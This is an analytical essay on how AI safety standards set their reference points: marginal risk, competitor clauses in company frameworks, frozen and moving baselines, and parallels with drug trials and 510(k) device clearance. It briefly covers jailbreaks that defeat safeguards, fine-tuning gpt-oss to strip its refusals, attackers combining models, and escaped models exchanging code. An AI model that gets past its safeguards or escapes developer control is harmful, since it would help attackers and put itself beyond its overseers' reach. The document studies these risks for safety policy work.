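FAR.AI gave all the companies its full findings before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Anthropic attributed its good result to sustained investment. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the findings were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because some failures are much more serious than others. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, did not answer a journalist's request for comment. Anka Reuel, a computer scientist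 at Stanford, argued that the protections used by Anthropic and OpenAI should become the default for all models.

Shah's objection applies to any standard that counts failures without weighing them. FAR.AI checks whether an answer is relevant and covers specific points, which excludes empty or evasive replies. But developers disagree about which failures matter. Gleave says one company may treat a finding as its highest priority while another replies that fixing it isn't on its roadmap.

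Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are ways past a model's safeguards, when it made Claude Fable 5 available again. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, later released a fuller proposal covering cyberattacks, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The proposal rates each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four points: how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Capability gain matters most. A jailbreak scores 0 on it for adding nothing beyond existing tools and 3 for restoring nearly the full capability of an unprotected model.

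The draft says it should not be relied on yet, and it doesn't cover chemical or biological weapons. With a comparable scale for those hazards, a minimum standard could forbid the most serious failures and limit the rest less strictly. Developers would then have less reason to fix many trivial failures while leaving a dangerous one in place.

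## Comparing risk with models already available

A developer can also compare a new model with the most dangerous one already released. In the five-model example, the reference point would be model E's violation rate of 7% instead of model A's 0.2%, so a new model would pass with a rate of 6.9%, almost 35 times A's. The rule "match the best available model" is demanding if "best" means safest, but if it means most capable and that model has weak safeguards, other developers could weaken theirs and still comply.

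How dangerous a model is depends on what it can do and who can access it, as well as its violation rate, so the model with the highest violation rate isn't necessarily the most dangerous.

### Two baselines for marginal risk

Marginal risk is the difference that a new model makes:

marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk under the baseline

The result of a risk comparison depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only 2023-level technology. The term "pre-AI" is loose, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models that people can already use.

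The same model can fail on the first baseline and pass on the second. Suppose that a company makes these estimates for a new model:

| World | Yearly probability of a serious attack |
|---|---|
| No modern AI | 1.0% |
| The new model only | 2.9% |
| Models already released | 3.0% |
| Models already released and the new model | 3.2% |

The new model adds 1.9 percentage points over the pre-AI baseline (2.9 − 1.0) but only 0.2 points over the post-AI baseline (3.2 − 3.0), because attackers can already get nearly all of the same help elsewhere. If the company's limit is 1 point, it can release the model under the post-AI baseline but not under the pre-AI one.

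Both figures are correct. The 0.2 points are the risk the model would add if the company released it tomorrow and nothing else changed. The 1.9 points are the risk from the model by itself, which matters to a government that wants every developer to add safeguards. If all the older models got effective safeguards, the new model's marginal risk would rise from 0.2 points towards 1.9 without any change to the model. A company can respond by strengthening the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but not on weights that people have already downloaded.

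*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. It recommends that developers state their baseline, and warns that under a post-AI baseline each release can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

### The case for comparing

One argument for using marginal risk is that total risk is hard to estimate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that a comparison can be informative even when both absolute figures are uncertain.

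Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, take this argument further. They work at Data61, part of the Australian science agency CSIRO, and their framework is for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. To measure the risk of either one directly, an organisation would need to know which of its decisions were right. Chen and colleagues list four reasons why it often can't:

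- Nobody can observe the answer. A court can't know what a detained defendant would have done if released.
- The answer comes too late, as when fraud by an approved supplier emerges years afterwards.
- Finding the answer would cost too much expert time.
- The organisation could collect the answer but doesn't want to.

They therefore compare the two systems on things anyone can observe, such as whether a system gives the same output when someone rewords the input. Risk in their formula has nine components, including security, fairness and cost. One system beats another only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. If neither beats the other, they call the two incomparable.

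In Chen and colleagues' case study, two people at an organisation score each application from 1 to 5, and a third steps in if the scores differ by more than a point. The organisation wants to replace one of the two reviewers with an AI system. Comparing the new process with the old one suits this decision well, because one replaces the other. But a new chatbot is usually added to those already available, so it can increase the total risk even if it is safer than all of them. Chen and colleagues also assume that the existing process is acceptable, though they admit that people often accept a process only because it hasn't failed badly or because they have nothing better.

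Comparing a new model with those already available also removes less uncertainty than it may seem to. Suppose a new model raises the share of attacks that succeed from 2% to 2.2%, and there are between 10 and 1,000 attempts a year. Successful attacks rise by 10% however many attempts there are. But the number of additional successful attacks is anywhere from 0.02 to 2 a year, which is proportionally as uncertain as the total. To judge whether the added harm is tolerable, a company still has to estimate the number of attempts.

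The other main argument for using marginal risk is that withholding a model may protect nobody. If a would-be attacker can get the same help from a search engine or a rival's model, a developer's refusal deprives honest users of the model's help and prevents little harm. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues applied this reasoning to open models in 2024. They asked researchers who claim that open models are dangerous to identify the threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without such models, and give evidence of the risk the models add. They also wanted these researchers to consider how easily defenders could respond and to state their assumptions. They found that, by this standard, the research available at the time was insufficient to show how much risk open models added. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the same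 criticism, saying that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

### What a company has to establish

The argument from futility can justify weaker safeguards as well as a release. A company may reason that its protections are pointless if a rival offers a similar model without them. Williams and colleagues break this claim into three steps:

1. The rival's model has passed the capability threshold in question.
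2. The rival's model lacks equivalent safeguards.
3. Weakening one's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

Companies struggle with the first step even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections, called ASL-3, before it had determined whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods. There are exceptions, such as when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025.

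The second step is harder, because companies keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider can't always detect them by using the model. Two companies may also achieve the same protection in different ways. Williams and colleagues note that companies seem to lack rigorous methods for measuring how well even their own safeguards work.

Mistakes at these steps are especially dangerous when a company overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates the rival's safeguards, because it will then conclude that it can relax its own safeguards. Competition also gives the company a motive to make both mistakes.

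Chance also makes the standard too lenient when a company uses the worst score among many models as its reference, which is the winner's curse in reverse. In the earlier example of ten models that all had a true violation rate of 0.5%, the worst score was about 8.7 violations on 1,000 prompts. A new model with a true rate of 0.8% would probably score better than that, although it is 1.6 times as likely as any of the ten to break the rules.

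### When total misuse stays the same

Suppose that a company gets the first two steps right, and a rival really does offer an equally capable model with no safeguards. Whether the third step holds depends on what attackers do. Williams and colleagues give three conditions for total misuse to stay the same:

- Attackers know about the rival's model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

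They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

An example shows how much the first two matter. Suppose that 1,000 people want help with an attack. Of these, 300 already use the rival's model, and 700 try a better-known model, which refuses them all. If 80% of the 700 know about the rival's model, and 75% of those manage to use it, then 60% will switch:

people helped now = 300 + 700 × 0.60 = 720

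If the well-known model drops its safeguards, all 1,000 attackers get help, an increase of 39%. The increase would be zero only if everyone it refused switched to a rival that would help them. Switching between two chatbot websites is probably easy, but switching from a website to an open model is harder because the attacker has to install the model on suitable hardware or rent it. Lowering safeguards to match an obscure rival is therefore hardest to justify for well-known models with many users.

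The third condition can fail even when two models have the same average ability. Suppose that an attack has four stages. The rival's model succeeds 90% of the time on each of the first two stages and 10% on each of the last two, while the other model has the opposite strengths. If the stages are independent,

success with either model alone = 0.9² × 0.1² ≈ 0.8%

success with the better model at each stage = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

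A benchmark that averaged the four stages would give both models 50%, so the company might conclude that its model offered attackers nothing new. In practice, one model would rarely be so much better at half the stages, but a smaller difference would still matter. The threat is realistic enough that Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt wrote a 2024 paper on how attackers can misuse combinations of models that are each safe alone.

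### Accidents and loss of control

A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or encourages someone's delusions harms its users whether or not a worse chatbot exists, because these accidents don't depend on an attacker's choice between models. Williams and colleagues therefore expect accidental harm to grow with the number of people exposed.

Suppose a large company has 50 million users and harms 1 in 100,000 of them each year, while a smaller rival has 1 million users and harms 1 in 10,000. Together they harm 600 people a year, 500 through the large company and 100 through the rival. If the large company relaxes its safeguards to the rival's level, it harms 5,000 people a year and the total rises to 5,100. That is more than eight times as many as before, although neither product is less safe than the rival's already was.

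The risk that developers lose control of a model also adds up. If each of n models has an independent probability p of causing such an event, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the total is 1% for one model and 1.99% for two, so the second model adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as the first. This calculation counts only separate failures, but Williams and colleagues point out that escaped models might also make one another more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

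Independence is a strong assumption, because developers use similar methods and a hidden flaw in one model may exist in others. For two models, the general formula is

total probability = p₁ + p₂ − probability that both fail

If two models each fail 1% of the time and both fail together 0.5% of the time, at least one fails 1.5% of the time. If they always fail together, that figure stays at 1% and the second model adds nothing to it. A company that relied on this overlap would have to defend its model by showing that it has the same flaws as its rival's.

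Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk from building AI depends heavily on what developers choose to do, and so objects to comparing it to rolling dice with a set chance of disaster. Suppose a careful company's model has a 0.1% chance of causing a loss of control, its rival's has a 1% chance, and the two risks are independent. The chance that at least one of the models causes a loss of control is then about 1.1%. If the careful company copies its rival's weaker precautions and its own risk rises to 1%, the combined chance rises to 1.99%.

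### Objections to marginal risk

Some critics reject the concept of marginal risk itself. *marginal risk is bs*, a blog post from what appears to be the AI researcher David Krueger's newsletter, The Real AI, calls it another excuse to keep building dangerous systems. The post compares AI companies with laboratories that modify viruses, and argues that a laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic is not excused by another laboratory being just as careless.

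This example is a weaker objection to using marginal risk than the post suggests. One such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two independent ones have a 21.4% chance. The second adds 10 percentage points, so it would also be unacceptable under a correct calculation of marginal risk. It can be excused only by assuming, without doing the calculation, that a second source of risk hardly matters.

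The post also has a moral objection, which is that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a good reason, but most people wouldn't accept it from someone who puts everyone's life in danger. Its practical objection is that developers ought to be agreeing not to build systems with unacceptable risks, and a rule that takes other developers' behaviour as given makes the lack of an agreement seem normal.

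Krueger's numerical argument drew the most interesting reply. With only three to ten leading developers, the post reasons, one developer's marginal risk should be no less than a third to a tenth of the total, and dividing a risk of human extinction by ten doesn't make it acceptable. A commenter answered with a counterexample. Three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone. Whichever gets there first decides the outcome, and its system has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The table compares this with the earlier case of models with an independent 1% risk each:

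| Developers | Total risk at 1% each | Added by the last | Total risk in the commenter's example | Added by the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00 points | 72.0% | 72.0 points |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.99 points | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 2.97% | 0.98 points | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

In the commenter's example, the third developer adds 2.9 points, far less than a third of 89.3. The post's author accepted the correction and added that the original reasoning works better when the risk is small, and that developers' risks also overlap because their technology is similar.

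Although the correction weakens the arithmetic, it strengthens the case against using marginal risk as a test. In the commenter's example, if any one of the three developers withdrew, the total risk would fall by only 2.9 points. A limit of 5 points per developer would therefore let all three continue, even though the chance of catastrophe is 89% and would fall to zero if they all withdrew. When each developer's risk is 1%, the three marginal risks add up to almost the total, so limiting each one also limits the total. Marginal risk is therefore most misleading when several developers could each cause the same disaster, which is also when the decision matters most.

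Another commenter replied that nobody justifies building advanced AI by its small marginal risk, and that developers build it because they expect to improve the odds of a good outcome. The author answered that the criticism was aimed at how institutions use marginal risk, whatever individual developers believe. The companies' safety policies contain evidence of such use.

Other industries rarely accept this kind of comparison. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an aviation company lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. French railways do compare new systems with existing ones under the GAMAB rule, but that rule sets a minimum level of safety and does not permit copying a worse operator.

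Courts may not accept the argument that a harm would have happened anyway because other models were available. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spent a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill without exposure at that mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five operators liable. An AI company that added a safeguard and then removed it because of a competitor could be in a worse position, since it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

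### Competitor clauses in company policies

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors:

| Company and date of framework | What the company compares | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Its safeguards with those of a developer that has passed, or is about to pass, a capability threshold | It may lower its required safeguards if the other developer's are not equivalent |
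| OpenAI, April 2025 | Its safeguards with those on another developer's High or Critical model | It may adjust its safeguards if the other developer's are not comparable |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model with publicly available ones that have weaker security | It may adjust the security level if capabilities are not meaningfully different |
| Meta, February 2025 | The world with and without this particular model | The model is "critical" only if a threat scenario would not occur without it |
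| Microsoft, February 2025 | Its model with current tools, including open-weight models | The additional capability counts in the risk assessment |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Its model with public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Only a material gain over these counts towards a threshold |

The clauses differ in how much they permit, and OpenAI's set the most conditions. OpenAI had to confirm rigorously that the other developer's model existed and lacked comparable safeguards, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It also had to keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim. Requiring more protective safeguards prevents OpenAI from becoming the least safe developer, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection. If the rival's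 safeguards stopped 10% of dangerous requests, safeguards that stopped 11% would satisfy it. The condition on overall risk therefore has to rule out safeguards that are too weak, and it is the third of GovAI's steps, which is the hardest to verify.

Meta's test has a different weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's commitment to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk. But a model reaches that threshold only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If two companies had models that could each help someone build the same weapon, an attacker could use either one, so on a literal reading neither model would be critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition.

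These clauses also affect one another. One unusually careful developer can tighten the standard for everyone when the safest model sets it, but under clauses like these, one careless developer can loosen it. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, and it could happen quickly if several companies reacted to the same release.

Google DeepMind has since revised its framework, in April 2026, and Anthropic has rewritten its own. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. In October 2024, Anthropic added the broader clause shown in the table. But its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels".

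Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen.

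The policy now has rules for marginal-risk arguments. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by its small share of that risk, it has to report on four further matters:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it expects from continuing
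- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must all approve the report. Anthropic also promises to estimate the absolute risk that remains for each threat, and to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk even if the company's marginal contribution is small. Readers should therefore see both the absolute and marginal estimates, which the earlier policy did not guarantee. The rules do not limit how much risk the argument can justify.

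A separate appendix compares Anthropic with its competitors in the other direction. Two of its commitments concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if it has to.

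Under a third, broader commitment, if a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match the result, but won't necessarily delay a release.

These commitments use the safer competitors as the reference, which is consistent with the previous section's argument for a minimum standard. However, because of the condition "all competitors", neither of the commitments to delay applies if two rivals have strong protections, a third has none, and Anthropic has no clear lead. Anthropic says it might still pause in such cases. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes an initially "rather negative" reaction to the rewrite but stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards.

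For one threshold, Anthropic uses something close to a pre-AI baseline. A model reaches the level for novel chemical and biological weapons if it lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic explains in a footnote that "otherwise" means with access only to the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's release in 2026 therefore can't change this threshold, although it can still affect what Anthropic decides to do once a model reaches it.

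### An open-weight release: gpt-oss

Marginal risk matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't undo a release. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025, it published its reasoning. Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company assumed that attackers would retrain the model to remove its refusals and improve its dangerous skills, so they did this themselves, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking exercises.

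The retrained gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High capability level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what was possible in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Both results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison with o3 is a test against a threshold. If o3 is below the High level and gpt-oss is weaker than o3 on the relevant tests, then gpt-oss is below the level too, as long as OpenAI classified o3 correctly. Only the comparison with open models measures what the release would add to the tools that attackers already had. According to OpenAI's model card, existing open models came close to the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, even without special training. This comparison was cautious, because attackers could presumably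 have improved those models too, which would have narrowed the gap.

An invented set of scores shows why the two kinds of reference model are not interchangeable. Suppose that attackers complete these shares of a set of dangerous tasks:

| What the attacker uses | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Web search | 15% |
| Best existing open model | 38% |
| New open model | 40% |
| Closed model with its safeguards off | 50% |

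The new model adds 25 points to web search and 2 points to the best open model, and is 10 points behind the closed one. But attackers seldom get the closed model with its safeguards off. If they get past the safeguards on 10% of tasks and use web search for the rest, they complete

0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 15% = 18.5%

Without the existing open model, releasing the new one would more than double what these attackers could do, even though a more capable closed model was already on the market. The case for release therefore depends on the existing open model, which scored 38%. If that score came from a test the developer ran badly, or if few attackers could operate the model, the case would be much weaker.

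*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* nevertheless bases the amount of testing an open model needs on how it compares with the best closed models. It reserves the most intensive evaluation, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and recommends standardised tests and shared safety guidance for those that match them. The new model in the table would therefore need less scrutiny than either group, although it is the most capable model that an attacker could use without any safeguards. The framework also proposes testing again after any material change in training, tools or form of release, which would partly make up for this. Releasing the weights of a previously closed model would count as such a change.

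### Comparison rules in the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows comparison with other models in two different ways. One is an exemption in Commitment 6 of its safety and security chapter, which requires developers to protect their models against theft unless the model is less capable than at least one whose parameters anyone can download. The case for a post-AI baseline, which takes existing models into account, is strongest here, because a thief has little to gain from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. Doubts about whether people know of the alternative, and how hard it is to switch, mostly don't apply. The exemption doesn't help the developers of leading closed models as long as these remain ahead of the open ones.

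Williams and colleagues read the code as allowing companies to compare their models with open models for security. They find it unclear whether companies may also use competitors' models to justify weaker protection in other areas, including the safeguards that prevent harmful behaviour.

The code's second comparison concerns "similarly safe or safer models", which can qualify for lighter duties, including an exemption from independent outside evaluation. The reference model must either have been on sale before the code appeared or have passed the code's full risk assessment. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, so the developer can't choose the riskiest model on the market. The new model must not create materially different ways of causing harm or score more than negligibly higher than the reference on relevant capability benchmarks.

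The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The code assumes that developers have this knowledge of their own models. For a competitor's model, the developer would have to obtain the information. The first two of GovAI's steps most often fail because this information is missing.

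## Moving, frozen and chained baselines

A reference model that is suitable today may not be in a few years, as new models appear and attackers find new methods. A tester can update the reference as this happens (a moving baseline) or hold it at a stated date or value (a frozen baseline). A chained baseline is a moving baseline in which each approved product can become the reference for the next.

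### How a moving baseline changes a standard

AILuminate's rule uses the worse of the two safest small open models, so in the five-model example the reference is model D's violation rate of 2%. Suppose another company releases a small open model with a rate of 1%. The two safest are then C and the new model, and the reference falls to 1%:

| Model | Violation rate | Grade with a 2% reference | Grade with a 1% reference |
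|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | Very Good | Very Good |
| B | 0.5% | Very Good | Very Good |
| C | 0.8% | Very Good | Good |
| D | 2% | Good | Fair |
| E | 7% | Poor | Poor |

D falls from Good to Fair and C from Very Good to Good, although neither model has changed. Ghosh and colleagues expected this tightening. It gives buyers useful information, because a safer alternative to D now exists.

The scale stops working if the reference becomes safe enough, because the limit for Excellent stays at 0.1%. With a reference rate of 0.2%, the limit for Very Good is also 0.1%, so no system can be graded Very Good. With a reference rate of about 0.07%, no system can be graded Good either. MLCommons would then have to lower the limit for Excellent or redesign the grades.

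A moving baseline can also loosen a standard. Suppose a regulator allows each release to be 10% riskier than the last. If every developer uses the whole allowance, the risk after ten releases is

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times the original risk

If a regulator allows each release to be up to 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth release after the original could be 2.6 times as risky as the original, an increase that would have failed in a single release. If the regulator compared every release with the original instead, the tenth could be at most 10% riskier than the original.

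Limits on added risk have the same weakness. In the earlier example of marginal risk, the yearly probability of a serious attack was 1% without modern AI and 3% with the models already released. Four releases that each added half a percentage point could have produced that increase, and each would have met a limit of one point. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and notes that an irresponsible developer can also shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable, which requires someone to estimate that total as well as each addition.

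### Non-inferiority trials and biocreep

Medicine has the same problem with new drugs. When an effective treatment exists, giving patients a placebo is often unethical, so researchers compare the new drug with the existing one. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new drug is worse by no more than a stated margin. A slightly weaker drug can still be worth having if it is cheaper or has fewer side effects.

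The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained how to set the margin in guidance from 2016:

1. Use earlier placebo trials to estimate the effect that the existing drug can be relied on to have. A cautious estimate is the lower end of the confidence interval.
2. Decide how much of that effect patients could afford to lose. For serious diseases, researchers often allow a loss of at most half.
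3. Accept the new drug only if the confidence interval for the difference between the drugs excludes a loss larger than this margin.

Suppose the existing drug cures 80% of patients and a placebo 60%. The estimated effect is 20 percentage points, with a confidence interval that starts at 15. Half of 15 gives a margin of 7.5 points.

A drug that cures 75% of patients could pass this test and become the comparator for the next trial. Repeating this can lead to a decline that statisticians call biocreep. If each new drug is 5 points worse than the last, cure rates fall from 80% to 75%, 70%, 65% and finally 60%, which is no better than a placebo.

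This is unlikely to happen by chance. With 1,000 patients in each group, a drug that is truly 5 points worse than its comparator has about a 27% chance of passing, because the trial would need a lucky result to exclude a loss of 7.5 points. The chance that four such drugs pass in a row is about 0.3%, even if nobody reduces the margin as the comparator gets weaker.

Siobhan Everson-Stewart and Scott Emerson studied biocreep in 2010 by simulating series of trials. They varied the quality of the new drugs, the choice of comparator and the way researchers allowed for uncertainty about the comparator's effect. They found biocreep was rare except when the comparator's effect changed from one trial to the next. For instance, an antibiotic may work well in its original placebo trials but much less well once bacteria become resistant. A new drug that matches it at that point may be barely better than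 a placebo.

AI safeguards can similarly become less effective when people share new jailbreaks. If a model stopped 95% of attacks in 2024 but would stop only 60% of today's, matching it on today's attacks is no longer a safe standard for a new model. Comparing the new model with the old one's recorded 95% would avoid this mistake, but only if the two sets of attacks were equally difficult.

Regulators guard against biocreep through the choice of comparator. ICH E9, the international guidelines on trial statistics, recommends comparing new drugs with a widely used therapy whose effect good trials have clearly established and measured. Using the best available treatment as the comparator also stops small losses from adding up. If every new drug in the example had to come within 7.5 points of the drug that cures 80%, its true cure rate would rarely be below 72.5%, however many generations followed.

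The simulation results are only partly reassuring for AI. A drug company doesn't usually want its drug to be weaker, but an AI developer may gain by using up the whole allowance, since looser safeguards can be cheaper and refuse fewer harmless requests. Company frameworks also rarely state a margin in advance. For example, OpenAI's clause on competitors forbids changes that "meaningfully" increase overall risk, without giving a number.

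A safety benchmark could use a numerical margin. Suppose the reference model has a violation rate of 2%, the margin is 0.5 percentage points, and the reference and new models each answer 12,000 independent prompts. A new model with the same true violation rate as the reference would pass about 79% of the time, while one with a true rate of 2.5% would pass about 2.5% of the time.

Careless testing makes this kind of approval easier. If many patients in a trial don't take their medicine, the two drugs will seem more alike, and the new one is more likely to pass. Similarly, if a safety test's prompts are so weak that nearly every model refuses them all, a dangerous new model will look much like the reference. A tester should therefore include an older, less safe model as a control, and distrust the result if the test doesn't separate that model from the reference.

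### Medical devices and the 510(k) route

Most medium-risk medical devices enter the US market under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which requires the manufacturer to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

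The predicate may itself have entered the market through 510(k), so a chain of comparisons can lead back to a device sold before May 1976, when Congress introduced the system. Regulators never systematically assessed the safety of those early devices. Every comparison in a chain can therefore be correct even though nobody has shown that any of the devices is safe.

DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, shows how long these chains can be. The company recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. In a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced its chain back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Some of these were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because they failed too often.

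The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the 510(k) process. In its 2011 report, the institute's committee concluded that the process generally did not evaluate safety and effectiveness, because the law required only equivalence, and that it could not become a reliable way to screen medium-risk devices. The committee recommended a new system combining checks before sale with monitoring afterwards. It also said it was not claiming that devices already cleared this way were unsafe.

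The FDA rejected the main recommendation. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device centre, said that the agency did not believe the process should be eliminated but was open to improving it. The FDA has since moved partly towards the critics' position. In 2018 it reported that nearly 20% of 510(k) clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old, and said it wanted manufacturers to use newer ones. In 2019 it began letting manufacturers of some well-understood types of device show that they meet published performance criteria instead of testing them directly against a predicate. Its 2023 draft guidance advises manufacturers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

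A newer predicate isn't necessarily safer, because it may be the latest in a chain of weak predicates. The performance criteria solve this problem better, but the FDA can set them only for types of device it knows enough about.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI limits chains in another way. It requires a reference model to be older than the code or to have passed a full risk assessment, so a model that qualified for lighter duties by comparison can't be the reference for the next one. Accepting older models resembles the 1976 decision to accept existing devices, but the code excludes older models whose risks seem unacceptable on other grounds.

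### Dated baselines in company frameworks

The Frontier Model Forum contrasts marginal risk with "static historical standards", which a developer sets at a particular time, such as 2023, and never adjusts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains both dated and undated baselines:

| Threshold | What OpenAI compares the model with |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
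| Self-improvement, High | The work of OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| Self-improvement, Critical | The pace of AI progress in 2024 |
| Cybersecurity, High | "Existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, with no date |

A model reaches the High level for biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic training meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. A rival's release can't change this threshold, but it might change the one for cybersecurity, at least on a literal reading. If a rival's model had already removed the existing bottlenecks, a new model would have none to remove.

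The choice of year also affects the result. Suppose people with basic training complete these shares of a set of dangerous tasks:

| Tools | Tasks completed | Gain from a new model that raises this to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 15% | 25 points |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 22% | 18 points |
| Best AI models available now | 38% | 2 points |

If a gain of 20 points counts as meaningful, the new model crosses the threshold against the 2021 baseline but not the 2023 one. A 2023 baseline, such as the one in Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, includes the help GPT-4 could already give.

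OpenAI combines its frozen baseline with a moving one. It compares a model with 2021 tools to decide whether the model has reached the High level in biology, but its Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models when judging whether the safeguards are sufficient. The fixed date ensures that a dangerous ability triggers a review of the safeguards, but it doesn't determine how strong they must be.

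A frozen baseline also can't prevent drift if nobody tests against it. OpenAI says a model fine-tuned or distilled from one below the High level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. If a company fine-tuned a model ten times, each gain might be too small to prompt a new assessment even if the total gain was large. Regularly testing against the 2021 baseline would reveal the total gain.

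In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with Californian and EU rules. The announcement described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document repeats the 2021 baseline in Tier 2 of its scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Tier 1 covers models with "minimal advantage" over publicly available information or search engines, but gives no date. If free chatbots count as publicly available information, a new model could fit both tiers, because it could offer little beyond those chatbots but far more help than the tools of 2021. Adding a date to Tier 1 would remove the ambiguity.

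A company can change even a dated baseline. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds the framework first set out, and that much of the document dates back to 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, links the rewrite to Astra, an OpenAI model that came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity.

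OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached a Critical level. It had good reason to, because the framework did not yet specify safeguards for that level and required OpenAI to halt development until it did. But a company also has the strongest motive to loosen a threshold just as its models reach it. Publishing the old and new versions together, and applying both to the same model, would let outsiders see which way the standard had moved.

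A company can also change which risks the framework covers. In the 2025 version, OpenAI removed persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of topics for further research. After that, a frozen baseline for either risk would not have affected a release decision. The 2026 governance framework includes both again, although OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory.

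### What freezing costs

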